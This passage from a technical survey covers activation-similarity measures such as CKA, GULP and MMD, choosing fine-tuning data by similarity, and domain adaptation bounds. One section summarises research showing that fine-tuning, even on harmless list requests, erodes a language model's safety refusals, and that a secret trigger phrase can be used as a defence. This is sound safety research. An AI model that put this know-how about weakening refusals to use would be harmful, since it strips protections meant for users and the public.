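Representational similarity analysis compares the rank order of the entries in two tables of dissimilarities between inputs. Linear predictivity, which is common in neuroscience, measures how accurately a regression can predict one network's activations from the other's. Bo and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because regression is too flexible. For example, a trained network's activations can predict an untrained network's well, although the two behave very differently.

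The results support using Procrustes or CKA for broad comparisons, but they are weaker evidence for subtle ones. The models included untrained copies of four architectures, and the measures that best separated trained from untrained models also had the highest correlations with behaviour. Much of a measure's correlation could come from this obvious contrast. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine finer differences, such as those between two training runs, where the measures did worst in tests by Ding and colleagues. The results also depend on using a linear classifier to read the activations, and a different kind of readout could favour other measures.

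### Distances based on predictions

A distance can also be defined in terms of predictions. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) proposes one based on ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Two representations are close under this distance if ridge regression gives similar predictions from both, whatever the task.

Let K be the centred linear Gram matrix of the first representation, rescaled so that the average squared length of its rows is 1, and let γ be the strength of the penalty. If y is a list of n targets, one for each input, then the predictions for those inputs are

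Sy, where S = K(K + nγI)⁻¹

With T as the same matrix for the second representation, the distance is

GULP² = ‖S − T‖²

If the targets have a mean square of 1, the mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions is at most GULP². The largest possible difference can be smaller than this bound, although Boix-Adserà and colleagues define GULP as the largest possible difference. For two uncorrelated representations with one neuron each, the largest mean squared difference is half of GULP². For independent random targets with variance 1, the expected mean squared difference on these inputs is exactly GULP²/n.

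The penalty determines how much weight each direction receives. S has the same eigenvectors as K but replaces each eigenvalue λᵢ with

λᵢ / (λᵢ + nγ)

Without a penalty, every direction with any variance gets a weight of 1, as in CCA. With a very strong penalty, the weight is approximately λᵢ/(nγ), which is proportional to the eigenvalue, as in CKA. GULP then approaches 0 because all predictions shrink towards 0, so the fair comparison with CKA is the cosine between S and T.

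The table compares X with the copy in which only the first neuron is tripled.

| Penalty γ | GULP | Cosine between S and T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.78 |

As the penalty gets stronger, the cosine falls from 1 (the value of CCA) to 0.78 (the value of linear CKA). With a weak penalty, the regression can undo the stretch by changing its weights, so both versions give nearly the same predictions. With a strong penalty, it relies mainly on the directions with the most variance, so the stretch affects its predictions. Whether a measure should ignore stretching therefore depends partly on how freely the model that uses the activations can adjust its weights.

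Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They assigned random numbers to 5,000 images as targets, fitted a ridge regression to predict these targets from each network's activations, and compared the predictions on new images. At each penalty, GULP with the same penalty matched the differences in predictions better than the other distances they tested. This confirms that the formula works on the tasks they designed it for, but the random targets were unrelated to the content of the images. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression, a common method for classification, GULP did not predict the differences well.

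In *Uniform Kernel Prober*, Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2025) replace the linear kernel in GULP with any bounded, continuous kernel, so the distance also covers nonlinear predictors. They tested it on 50 networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, again using random targets, but with Gaussian kernel regression. Their distance correlated strongly with the differences in predictions, while linear CKA and CCA correlated much less. Gaussian CKA did about as well as theirs, so most of the improvement seems to come from matching the kernel to the task.

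Both distances satisfy the triangle inequality and need no labels. But to use them, a researcher has to know roughly what kind of predictor will use the activations. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur suggest choosing a rotation-invariant kernel for tasks in which rotating an image should not change the prediction. This suggestion confuses two kinds of rotation. The kernel ignores rotations of the activations, but rotating an image does not necessarily rotate its activations.

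### Similar outputs from dissimilar activations

The reverse inference, from similar behaviour to similar activations, can also fail. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, study models that give label y for input x a probability proportional to

exp(f(x)·g(y))

Here f(x) is the activation vector in the last layer before the output, and g(y) is a vector of weights for the label y. Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, the activations of one are an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

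Nielsen and colleagues prove that this guarantee breaks down when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Their counterexample works as follows:

1. In the first model, the inputs of each class form a cluster that points towards the weight vector of their label.
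2. The second model has the same clusters and weight vectors, but assigns them to different labels, so each class has different neighbours.
3. Lengthening all the weight vectors makes both models more confident in the same top label, and the probabilities of all other labels approach 0.

Two models may both be almost certain that an image shows a cat, although one ranks "dog" second and the other ranks "ship" second. As their weight vectors get longer, the KL divergence between their predictions approaches 0 because the models disagree only about very unlikely labels, but their activations do not change. In a simulation, lengthening the weight vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the activations stayed at or below 0.001, which implies that linear CKA was also close to 0.

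They looked for the same effect in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, with only two neurons in the layer before the output. In one training run, the truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters, and in another it lay between the automobile and horse clusters. The two networks had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

This shows that networks with similar performance can have different activations, but the two networks' outputs also differed. The KL divergence between them was about 1.13, almost as large as the loss of 1.19. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.30 for the correct label, whereas the proof relies on the networks being nearly certain. With only two neurons, the clusters have to share a plane, and it's unclear how often such rearrangements occur in layers with hundreds of neurons.

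Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between outputs, based on the variance of differences in log-probability. It takes unlikely labels into account, because a change in probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.05. They prove that if this distance is at most ε and the layer has M neurons, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two neurons and about 0.0001 for 4,096. The two CIFAR-10 networks had a distance of about 1.55, so the bound does not limit how dissimilar their representations could be.

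In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs, as measured by this distance, and more similar activations. The theory covers only the last layer and the label weights, and earlier layers can differ in further ways.

### How the dataset changes the comparison

A similarity score also depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 image models on 23 datasets and found that the average correlation between two datasets' CKA scores was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. A pair of models that is relatively similar on one dataset tends to be relatively similar on another, but there are many exceptions. Scores on datasets of medical images and aircraft correlated least with scores on the other datasets.

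The training objective had the largest effect on how consistent the similarities were. They were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent between image classifiers and models trained to match images with text. Architecture and model size mattered less. However, the effect of the objective is hard to separate from that of the training data, because only the models trained on images with text had used the very largest datasets.

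The researchers also compared CKA with the difference in accuracy between each pair of models. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar activations usually had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, the relationship was weak, and many pairs had high accuracy but low CKA. The researchers think models can succeed with different features because varied images offer more contextual clues. On specialised datasets, including medical images, the correlation was consistently low.

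A high CKA on one dataset is therefore limited evidence about behaviour on another. Even on the same dataset, two models with equal accuracy may make different mistakes, which this comparison could not detect.

### Moving probes between language models

If two language models have similar activations, a probe trained on one might work on the other after a linear map converts the activations. One researcher tried this in a small, informal experiment posted online, with six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The researcher first computed debiased CKA on 10,000 texts, using nine layers per model.

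| Pair of models | Highest debiased CKA | Average over layer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3B and Gemma 2B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The similarity between families was weak but unlikely to be chance, since none of 500 shuffles gave a score as high as the real ones. The highest score between the two Llama models came from their earliest layers, probably because both models split text into tokens the same way.

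The researcher then used general text to learn a linear map between two models, and used the map to transfer probes. Between the Llama models, a transferred probe for recognising sports news was 97% accurate, compared with 98.6% for one trained directly on the target model. From Gemma to Qwen, transferred probes were only 71% accurate on the same task, 64% on detecting toxic text and close to the chance level of 50% on sentiment.

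Probes that predict the next token showed a larger gap. Between the Llama models, the transferred probe was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a probe trained on the target model. Between Gemma and Qwen, it was right 4.9% of the time, but the two models' own predictions matched in only 10.3% of cases, so even a perfect map could not have done much better.

The pattern fits the idea that higher CKA goes with better transfer, but the researcher transferred probes between only two pairs of models, one from the same family and one from different families. The pairs also differ in tokenisation and probably in training data, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of similar activations. In the transfer from Gemma to Qwen, a map learned from the news texts themselves unexpectedly gave an accuracy of only 50%, worse than the map learned from general text. This suggests that some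 of the failures came from fitting the map poorly.

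## Experiments that use activation similarity to choose training data

In the earlier example, a team wants a language model to answer medical questions better. If the team can fine-tune on only one of four training sets, it can first score how similar each set's activations are to those of the questions, then train on the set with the best score. This is source selection by activation similarity. To test whether the score works, researchers have to train on every candidate set and compare the results with the score's ranking.

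### How to judge a ranking

Suppose the model answers 60% of the medical questions correctly before fine-tuning, and 71% after training on set A, 70% on B, 62% on C and 55% on D. The table compares two rankings of these sets with a random choice.

| Ranking, best first | Top choice correct? | Regret | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | No | 1 point | 0.67 |
| A, D, C, B | Yes | 0 points | 0 |
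| Random | 25% of the time | 6.5 points on average | 0 on average |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of target tasks for which the highest-ranked candidate really is the best. Regret is the performance lost by training on the highest-ranked candidate instead of the best one. The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of candidates:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

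Regret is the most relevant measure for a team that will train only once. Under top-1 accuracy, choosing B is a complete failure, even though B scores only one point below the best candidate. Kendall's tau can be low even when the best candidate is ranked first, if the rest of the order is wrong. Many studies of transfer use a weighted version of tau, in which mistakes near the top count more.

All three measures need many target tasks to be reliable, because a random ranking of four candidates has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. They also don't show whether training helps. Training on set D makes the model worse, and if every candidate did the same, training on the top set in a perfect ranking would still make the model worse.

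### Final performance and gain

Researchers can measure the benefit of transfer by the model's final performance or by its gain over a model without transfer. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, define the gain as

(P − R) / P

where P is the performance of a pre-trained network after fine-tuning on the target, and R is the performance of the same network trained on the target from random weights. Dai, Raffiee and colleagues, in *Evaluating Transferability in Retrieval Tasks*, a 2024 conference paper, instead divide by the largest possible gain:

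(P − R) / (1 − R)

With one target and one network, R is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates by final performance or by either kind of gain gives the same order. The orders can differ when R varies, which happens when a study pools results from several targets or networks.

| Target | R | P | (P − R) / P | (P − R) / (1 − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
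| Hard | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Transfer to the easy target looks more successful when judged by final performance or by the second definition of gain, but transfer to the hard target looks more successful by the first definition. A distance between two datasets does not directly measure how hard the target is, so it has a better chance of predicting gain than of predicting final performance.

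For language models, the model before fine-tuning is usually the sensible baseline, because few people would train one from random weights on a dataset as small as a few hundred medical questions.

### A procedure for source selection

A careful test of a similarity score has eight steps:

1. Choose the model. It should be the one that the team will fine-tune, with its weights as they are before training, and the same for every dataset.
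2. Choose the layer in advance, or use other targets for which the best candidate is already known. Trying every layer and reporting the one that best matches the results makes the score look more accurate than it is.
3. Pool the activations over tokens in the same way for every dataset, so that each example gives one vector. The prompt format should also be the same, because otherwise the score may reflect formatting.
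4. Draw equally many examples from each candidate, since small-sample bias depends on the number of rows.
5. Normalise every dataset with the same means and standard deviations. For Gaussian MMD, use one bandwidth for all candidates.
6. Compute a measure that does not need matching rows, such as the centroid distance, the unbiased MMD or second-moment alignment.
7. Rank the candidates, then repeat the ranking with new random samples. If two candidates keep changing places, the score cannot separate them.
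8. Check the ranking by fine-tuning on every candidate with the same number of examples and training steps, using several random seeds. Test on target examples that played no part in the scoring.

The check should also include simple alternatives, such as a random choice, the largest candidate and no fine-tuning. Once a score has passed this test on enough targets, a team can save effort by skipping the last step on new ones.

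### Distances between image datasets

The largest study, by Sorkhei and colleagues, compared 23 existing scores in more than 42,000 experiments on 16 image datasets. In the main experiment, they pre-trained networks on four source datasets: ImageNet and separate collections of birds, scenes, and animal and plant species. They fine-tuned each network on 12 target datasets, ranging from pets and aircraft to aerial and medical images. For each source, they calculated the weighted Kendall correlation between each score and the fine-tuning results across the targets.

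Five of the scores measure the distance between the source and target images in a network's activations. The Kernel Inception Distance is an MMD with a polynomial kernel. The Fréchet Inception Distance fits a normal distribution to each dataset and compares the two distributions. The others in the table are the earth mover's distance between class averages and the average distance from each target image to its nearest source image.

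Sorkhei and colleagues also propose a nearest-neighbour estimator, which doesn't use the source images. It classifies a held-out 20% of the labelled target images, using the labels of each image's 200 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity among the other 80%. The score is the classification accuracy, which measures how well the pre-trained network already separates the target's classes.

The table gives correlations averaged over the four sources. Positive values mean that smaller distances, or higher scores, went with better results.

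| Score | Final performance | Gain over random weights |
|---|---|---|
| MMD with a polynomial kernel | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance | −0.20 | 0.59 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.31 | 0.59 |
| Nearest-source distance | −0.26 | 0.65 |
| Average of all five distances | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fewer classes in the target | 0.55 | −0.63 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimator | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The fifth distance, which compares the overall shapes of the two sets of points, had a correlation of only 0.18 with gain. The other four predicted gain moderately well, but their correlations with final performance were negative. The target's difficulty explains much of this, as its number of classes alone predicted final performance almost as well as the nearest-neighbour estimator did.

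The estimator's 0.90 is impressive, but it had the advantage of estimating both parts of the gain, whereas a distance between datasets gives a single number. To predict gain, Sorkhei and colleagues computed the estimator's accuracy with both the pre-trained network and a random one, then combined the two values in the same way as P and R. The estimator also needs labels for the target.

Another experiment kept the categories the same and changed only the style of the images, for example from photographs to sketches. The earth mover's distance predicted gain slightly better than the Fréchet distance and MMD, and all three did better than most scores designed to predict transfer. The nearest-neighbour estimator again predicted gain best.

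These results support MMD as a rough guide to gain, but the correlations rank targets for a fixed source, while choosing training data requires ranking sources for a fixed target. A distance may correctly show that ImageNet is a better source for recognising pets than for interpreting aerial images, but fail to show whether ImageNet or the collection of scenes is the better source for aerial images. The best distance also varied by source. It was the earth mover's distance for ImageNet and the Fréchet distance for birds.

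### Choosing a source for one target

In *TLDChoiceNet*, Ning and Braza (2026) rank source datasets for a fixed target task, recognising 22 classes of plant leaves. They trained a small image network on each candidate dataset, froze its early layers and fine-tuned the rest on the leaf images. Their main comparison used three sets of plant-disease images and six sets of dissimilar images, such as birds, as candidates.

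They tested two simple scores. The distribution distance does not use activations. It compares the mean, skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis of the pixel values:

distance = √((difference in means)² + (difference in skewness)² + (difference in kurtosis)²)

The average class correlation between two datasets is the mean correlation over all pairs of class averages, with one from each dataset. Each class average is the average of the activations that the class's images produce in a network already trained on ImageNet.

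In a straight-line fit, the pixel distance explained 89% of the variance in accuracy after fine-tuning, and the class correlation explained 97%. These figures are much less informative than they look, because the nine points form two distant clusters. Networks trained on plant diseases reached 84.5% to 89.0% accuracy, while the others reached 15.5% to 25.4%. Almost any score that separates plants from other images would therefore give a good straight-line fit.

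The published values can also be used to calculate the regret. Both scores ranked the same set of plant images first. That set gave an accuracy of 84.5%, a regret of 4.5 points, compared with an average regret of about 47 points for a random choice. Within the six dissimilar sets, the class correlation was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.06). The pixel distance had a correlation of −0.79 with accuracy, in the expected direction, but six sets are too few to establish a difference between the two scores.

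Activations separated the plant images from the dissimilar ones more clearly than pixels did. When Ning and Braza calculated the class correlation from raw pixels, it averaged 0.51 for plant images and 0.44 for the dissimilar ones. With activations, the averages were 0.49 and 0.27. The evidence supports using activations to rule out clearly unsuitable sources, but not to choose among plausible ones.

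They also trained a network that used the activations from both datasets to predict accuracy after fine-tuning. Its mean squared error was 0.031, which is a typical error of about 18 percentage points. That is larger than the gain from pre-training on similar images, which improved accuracy by only about 15 points over random weights in the same results. An earlier version, which used the pre-trained network's weights instead of its activations, had a typical error of about 39 points, or 68 when both the source and the target were new.

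### MMD for retrieval tasks

A retrieval system turns queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors best match the query's. Dai and colleagues use MMD to predict how well a pre-trained model will do this after fine-tuning. Their main score, RetMMD, works as follows:

1. Pick 100 queries at random, with 5 relevant and 50 irrelevant documents for each.
2. Compute the vectors of all these documents with the pre-trained model, and reduce their dimensions with principal component analysis.
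3. For each query, calculate the unbiased MMD² between the relevant and irrelevant documents.
4. Combine the results, giving rare queries more weight if necessary.

For RetMMD, a high MMD is good because it means the model already separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones. RetMMD therefore ranks models for a given dataset rather than training sets for a given model.

On seven image and text datasets, the weighted Kendall correlation between RetMMD and performance after fine-tuning ranged from 0.52 to 1. On every dataset except FEVER, a fact-checking collection, RetMMD did better than a competing method that fits a normal distribution to each class. On FEVER, the competing method scored 0.67 and RetMMD 0.52. However, few models were tested, and the perfect correlation comes from only four models that match images with text.

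On a collection of medical documents, the Gaussian kernel ranked six text models in order of their performance after fine-tuning, except for a tie between the two weakest. The linear kernel, which gives the squared distance between centroids, ranked the two best models last. This result doesn't rule out centroid distance for source selection, because its raw values depend on the scale of each model's vectors, which is a problem when comparing models but not when comparing datasets within one model.

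Dai and colleagues suggest choosing the kernel that best separates relevant from irrelevant documents, which requires no fine-tuning. They also mention choosing the kernel whose scores best match known results. That would make the score look better than it is unless the researcher then tests it on different models or datasets.

In a smaller experiment, Sorkhei and colleagues measured distances between datasets. They represented each query by the average of its relevant items, then used MMD to compare the source's averages with the target's. With ImageNet as the source and several other image datasets as targets, this distance correlated significantly with the gain from pre-training. The earth mover's distance also correlated significantly, so the result does not depend on MMD. As in their main experiment, they ranked targets for a fixed source.

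### What CKA can contribute

CKA requires corresponding rows of the two activation matrices to come from the same input, so it can help with source selection only indirectly. It can compare the layers of one network, or networks trained on different data, as Vance and Flynn did.

Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, compared layers to see whether a network would work on unfamiliar data. Their networks use simulated maps to estimate how much matter the universe contains and how strongly that matter clumps. Two simulation programs, TNG and SIMBA, produce somewhat different maps, so a network trained on one program's maps may fail on the other's.

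| Type of map | Trained on | Tested on | R² for amount of matter | R² for clumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas temperature | TNG | TNG | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gas temperature | TNG | SIMBA | 0.16 | −10.61 |
| Total matter | SIMBA | SIMBA | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Total matter | SIMBA | TNG | 0.99 | 0.98 |

R² is 1 for perfect estimates and negative for estimates worse than always guessing the average. When the temperature network failed on the SIMBA maps, CKA between its layers was much higher than on familiar maps, and large blocks of layers had nearly the same representation. The total-matter network did not fail, and its pattern of CKA between layers looked about the same for both simulations. High similarity between layers was therefore a warning sign in this case.

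Gondhalekar and colleagues suggest using this sign to choose which simulations to train on, but they did not test the idea. The evidence is also weak. It comes from two networks, and the maps of total matter differed less between the two simulations, which could explain both the good estimates and the unchanged CKA. A few maps with very large activations could also produce such blocks, as Nguyen and colleagues found in other image networks.

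In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared copies of BERT that differed only in the fine-tuning run, like those in the HANS test by Ding and colleagues. All 100 copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. The researchers took the ten that did best and the ten that did worst on one part of HANS, and connected the early layers of one to the later layers of another.

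Connecting two copies at an early layer hardly reduced accuracy. After about three quarters of the layers, connecting a good copy to a bad one reduced it considerably, while connecting two copies from the same group still reduced it very little. CKA also distinguished the groups only in the later layers. Both methods used ordinary sentences and found a difference that ordinary test accuracy had missed.

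The random variation between copies also limits what source selection can achieve. All 100 copies had the same training data, so a score computed before training would have predicted the same performance for all of them. Researchers who fine-tune only once on each candidate training set may mistake this variation for a difference between the sets.

### Overlapping data and overlapping tasks

CKA between networks could help to identify related data if similar training sets reliably produced similar networks. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this premise in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by training pairs of networks on datasets with a controlled overlap. In one experiment, both networks learned the same classes, but the share of training examples they had in common varied from none to all.

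For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, the fitted line was

CKA = 0.45 + 0.12 × overlap

Two networks with no training images in common had a CKA of about 0.45, compared with 0.57 for two trained on exactly the same images. For small language models trained on Shakespeare, CKA rose from 0.80 with no shared text to 0.87 with identical text. Sharing examples increased similarity only a little, probably because networks already learn similar things from separate samples of the same source.

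The task had a larger effect. Li and colleagues built a dataset of 800,000 images that each contain a coloured shape and a digit. They trained pairs of networks on the same images but varied the labels. In the least similar pair, one network learned the shapes and the other the digits. In the intermediate pairs, each network learned two properties, one of which they shared. In the most similar pair, both learned shape, colour and digit. The fitted CKA rose with task similarity, from about 0.01 to 0.33 and then 0.65.

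This matters for source selection because the images were the same in every condition. If a researcher ran them through one fixed model, every distance between the two training sets would be 0, whether or not the labels agreed. Scores that take labels into account are meant to detect differences in the labels. With language models, the researcher can also take the activations at the end of the answer, so that they depend on both the question and the answer.

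In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied how many classes the two networks shared, which changed the data and the task together. On CIFAR-100 images, CKA unexpectedly fell by 0.11 as the overlap rose from no classes to all of them, although it rose on images of digits and house numbers. They attribute the fall to the larger range of the features at high overlap, but range alone cannot explain it, because CKA ignores the overall scale of the activations. The experiments measure only the similarity between networks, and do not test whether a higher CKA predicts better transfer.

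### Similarity to safety-training data

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but further fine-tuning often weakens this safeguard, even when the new data are harmless. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the safeguard weakens more when the fine-tuning data resemble the data used for safety training.

Developers rarely publish their safety-training data, so Hsiung and colleagues trained their own models, starting with the base version of Llama-2-7B:

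1. They fine-tuned the base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations, without any safety data, and used the result to compute activations.
2. They collected about 7,700 harmful prompts and paired them with the responses of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model that already had safety training. Typical responses were refusals.
3. They represented each safety example, and each example from the later fine-tuning task, by the last layer's activations at the last token of the answer.
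4. They calculated each safety example's average cosine similarity to all the examples in the task. They then selected the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar safety examples, the same number of the least similar, and a random sample.
5. They trained a separate model with each selection, fine-tuned it on the task and tested it with harmful requests.

The harmfulness score is the share of the model's answers that a classifier labels unsafe. The experiment varied the safety data and kept the fine-tuning task the same, whereas ordinary source selection varies the fine-tuning data.

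The similarity score is neither CKA nor MMD, but it is close to a comparison of centroids. If u is a safety example's activation vector scaled to length 1, and vⱼ are the scaled vectors of the m task examples, then

average cosine similarity = (1/m) Σⱼ u·vⱼ = u·v̄

where v̄ is the average of the scaled task vectors. The score therefore depends on the direction of a safety example relative to the task's average, and ignores the spread and clusters of the task's activations.

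Two of the four tasks were meant to be harmful. One contained 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The other contained 100 innocent requests for lists, such as three tips for staying healthy, which earlier tests had shown to be surprisingly damaging. The two ordinary tasks were Alpaca, which has 52,000 general instructions, and SAMSum, which has 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the harmfulness scores, in per cent, of Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples.

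| Fine-tuning task | No safety data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 63.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Lists | 79.0 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| Harmful answers | 75.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| Alpaca | 55.3 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| SAMSum | 55.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |

All three selections made the model about equally safe at first. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the most similar safety data was the least safe on every task except the one with harmful answers. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-2-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Across the four models, four tasks and two sample sizes, the least similar safety data gave a lower harmfulness score than the most similar in 31 of 32 comparisons. The average difference was 6 points and the largest was 20, for Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum.

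The consistency of the results is more convincing than any single comparison. Nearly all the scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests about 300 test requests. With that many requests, the difference between two models' scores would have a standard error of about 4 points if their answers varied independently, and many of the differences are no larger than that.

A more serious problem is that, for three of the four models, the versions with the most and least similar safety data already differed in safety before they were fine-tuned on the task. The table shows the harmfulness score with the most similar safety data minus the score with the least similar, before and after fine-tuning. The differences are averaged over both sample sizes and, after fine-tuning, also over the four tasks.

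| Model | Difference before the task (points) | Difference after the task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 4.6 |

On average, the difference was 4.5 points before fine-tuning and 6.0 after it, so most of it was present before fine-tuning began. This comparison is crude, because harmfulness rose steeply in all the models and an early difference may not carry over in full. But it allows for another explanation, which is that safety examples that all resemble one task may cover a narrower range of harmful requests and so give weaker protection from the start. Llama-2-7B, the clearest test of damage during fine-tuning, had the smallest average difference.

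The three selections did not always rank as expected either. In 6 of the 32 comparisons, the model with the most similar safety data was safer than the one with random data, and five of these involved Alpaca. In 10 of 16 comparisons, using all 7,700 safety examples gave a lower harmfulness score than using only the 5,000 least similar ones. The results therefore give little support for discarding safety data that resemble a task.

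Hsiung and colleagues also tested two defences on Llama-2-7B. One mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The other adds examples with a secret trigger phrase that the model learns to associate with safe answers, and the provider includes this phrase in the prompt. The least similar safety data gave better results in all 16 comparisons with these defences. On Alpaca, with 5,000 safety examples, mixing in examples reduced harmfulness to 27.7% for the most similar data and 17.3% for the least similar, while the trigger phrase reduced it to 14.7% and 5.7%.

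The similarity of fine-tuning examples to one another may also matter. In a preliminary experiment, Hsiung and colleagues divided Alpaca into 20 clusters using the activations of its examples, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list requests. This damaged safety more than fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method had picked for their similarity to explicitly harmful data. The researchers chose the cluster because it contained lists, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of format.

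They attribute the main result to safety training on a narrow range of data close to the later task, which they say produces a safeguard that further training easily overwrites. They recommend that developers keep safety data private so that attackers cannot imitate it. They suggest that companies offering fine-tuning keep several safety-trained models and use the one whose safety data least resemble a customer's data.

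Researchers choose similar source data in the hope that it will help, but here similarity went with harm. Both outcomes are possible because training on an example probably changes a model's behaviour most on inputs with similar activations, and whether the change is an improvement depends on the answers in the training data. Medical training data contain the kind of answer that the medical target requires, whereas ordinary instruction data train a model to comply in situations where the safety data trained it to refuse. A team that selects training data by similarity to a target should therefore also measure how similar those data are to data for the abilities it wants the model to keep.

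### No direct comparison of the three measures

None of these studies directly compares CKA, MMD and Euclidean distance as predictors of transfer for fine-tuned language models or probes. The closest is by Sorkhei and colleagues, where the correlations with gain were 0.65 for the nearest-source distance and 0.58 for MMD. With only 12 targets for each source, this difference is too small to show which measure predicts gain better. The study did not include CKA or the centroid distance.

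A fair test of the measures would also have to account for their different requirements. The centroid distance and MMD require only the original model and samples of the data. To use CKA, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of the model on each candidate dataset and another on the target, then compare the copies on the same target texts. Vance and Flynn got their strongest correlation from a comparison of this kind. But a researcher who has already trained a copy on every candidate could simply test each one on the target.

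## Why similar activations can fail to predict transfer

A team that ranks training sets by activation distance assumes that training on the closest set will give the best results on the target. A standard domain adaptation theorem (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows what else must be true for this assumption to hold. The theorem concerns a predictor that is trained on source data and applied to target data, without training on target labels.

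### A bound on the target error

Let h be a predictor that answers yes or no, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target inputs that it gets wrong. Suppose h belongs to a collection H, such as all linear classifiers on one layer's activations. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ

D is a divergence between the two sets of inputs. For any two predictors in H, one can ask how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs, and D is the largest difference between these two rates. λ is the joint error, the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single predictor in H can achieve. If h* is that predictor, the proof takes three steps:

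1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree on the target at most D more often than on the source.
3. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Activation distances provide information only about D, and only indirectly. Like MMD, D is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over a collection of functions. But a linear classifier can switch from "no" to "yes" over an arbitrarily short distance, and the smooth functions used in Gaussian MMD cannot, so a small MMD does not guarantee a small D.

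The joint error depends on the labels of both datasets. Suppose two datasets both produce the activation matrix X. In the first, the rows (1,0) and (0,1) are labelled "yes" and the rows (−1,0) and (0,−1) are labelled "no". In the second, the labels are reversed. The centroid distance, MMD and D are all 0 because the activations are identical. A classifier that answers "yes" when an input's two activations add up to more than 0 makes no errors on the first dataset and gets every input wrong on the second. Any predictor that is right about an input in one dataset is wrong about it in the other, so λ = 1 and the bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. This could happen if two companies labelled the same comments, but a 1 meant "abusive" at one company and "acceptable" at the other.

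Smaller disagreements matter too. If two datasets have identical inputs but different labels for 10% of them, λ is at least 0.1.

The bound is an imperfect guide to choosing data. It is only an upper limit, so the candidate with the lower bound can still give the higher error. It also treats the activations as fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes them. And if the team has even a few target labels, it can discover the reversal and swap the two answers, which makes the "opposite" dataset as useful as the target's own data.

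### Identical activations, different updates

Sweeney looks at how training changes the weights. The output layer of a language model multiplies the final activation vector a by a weight matrix, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The error vector e is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. One training example changes the output weights in proportion to

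g = a ⊗ e

which contains the product of every activation with every error. Two examples can therefore have the same activations and still change the weights for different tokens.

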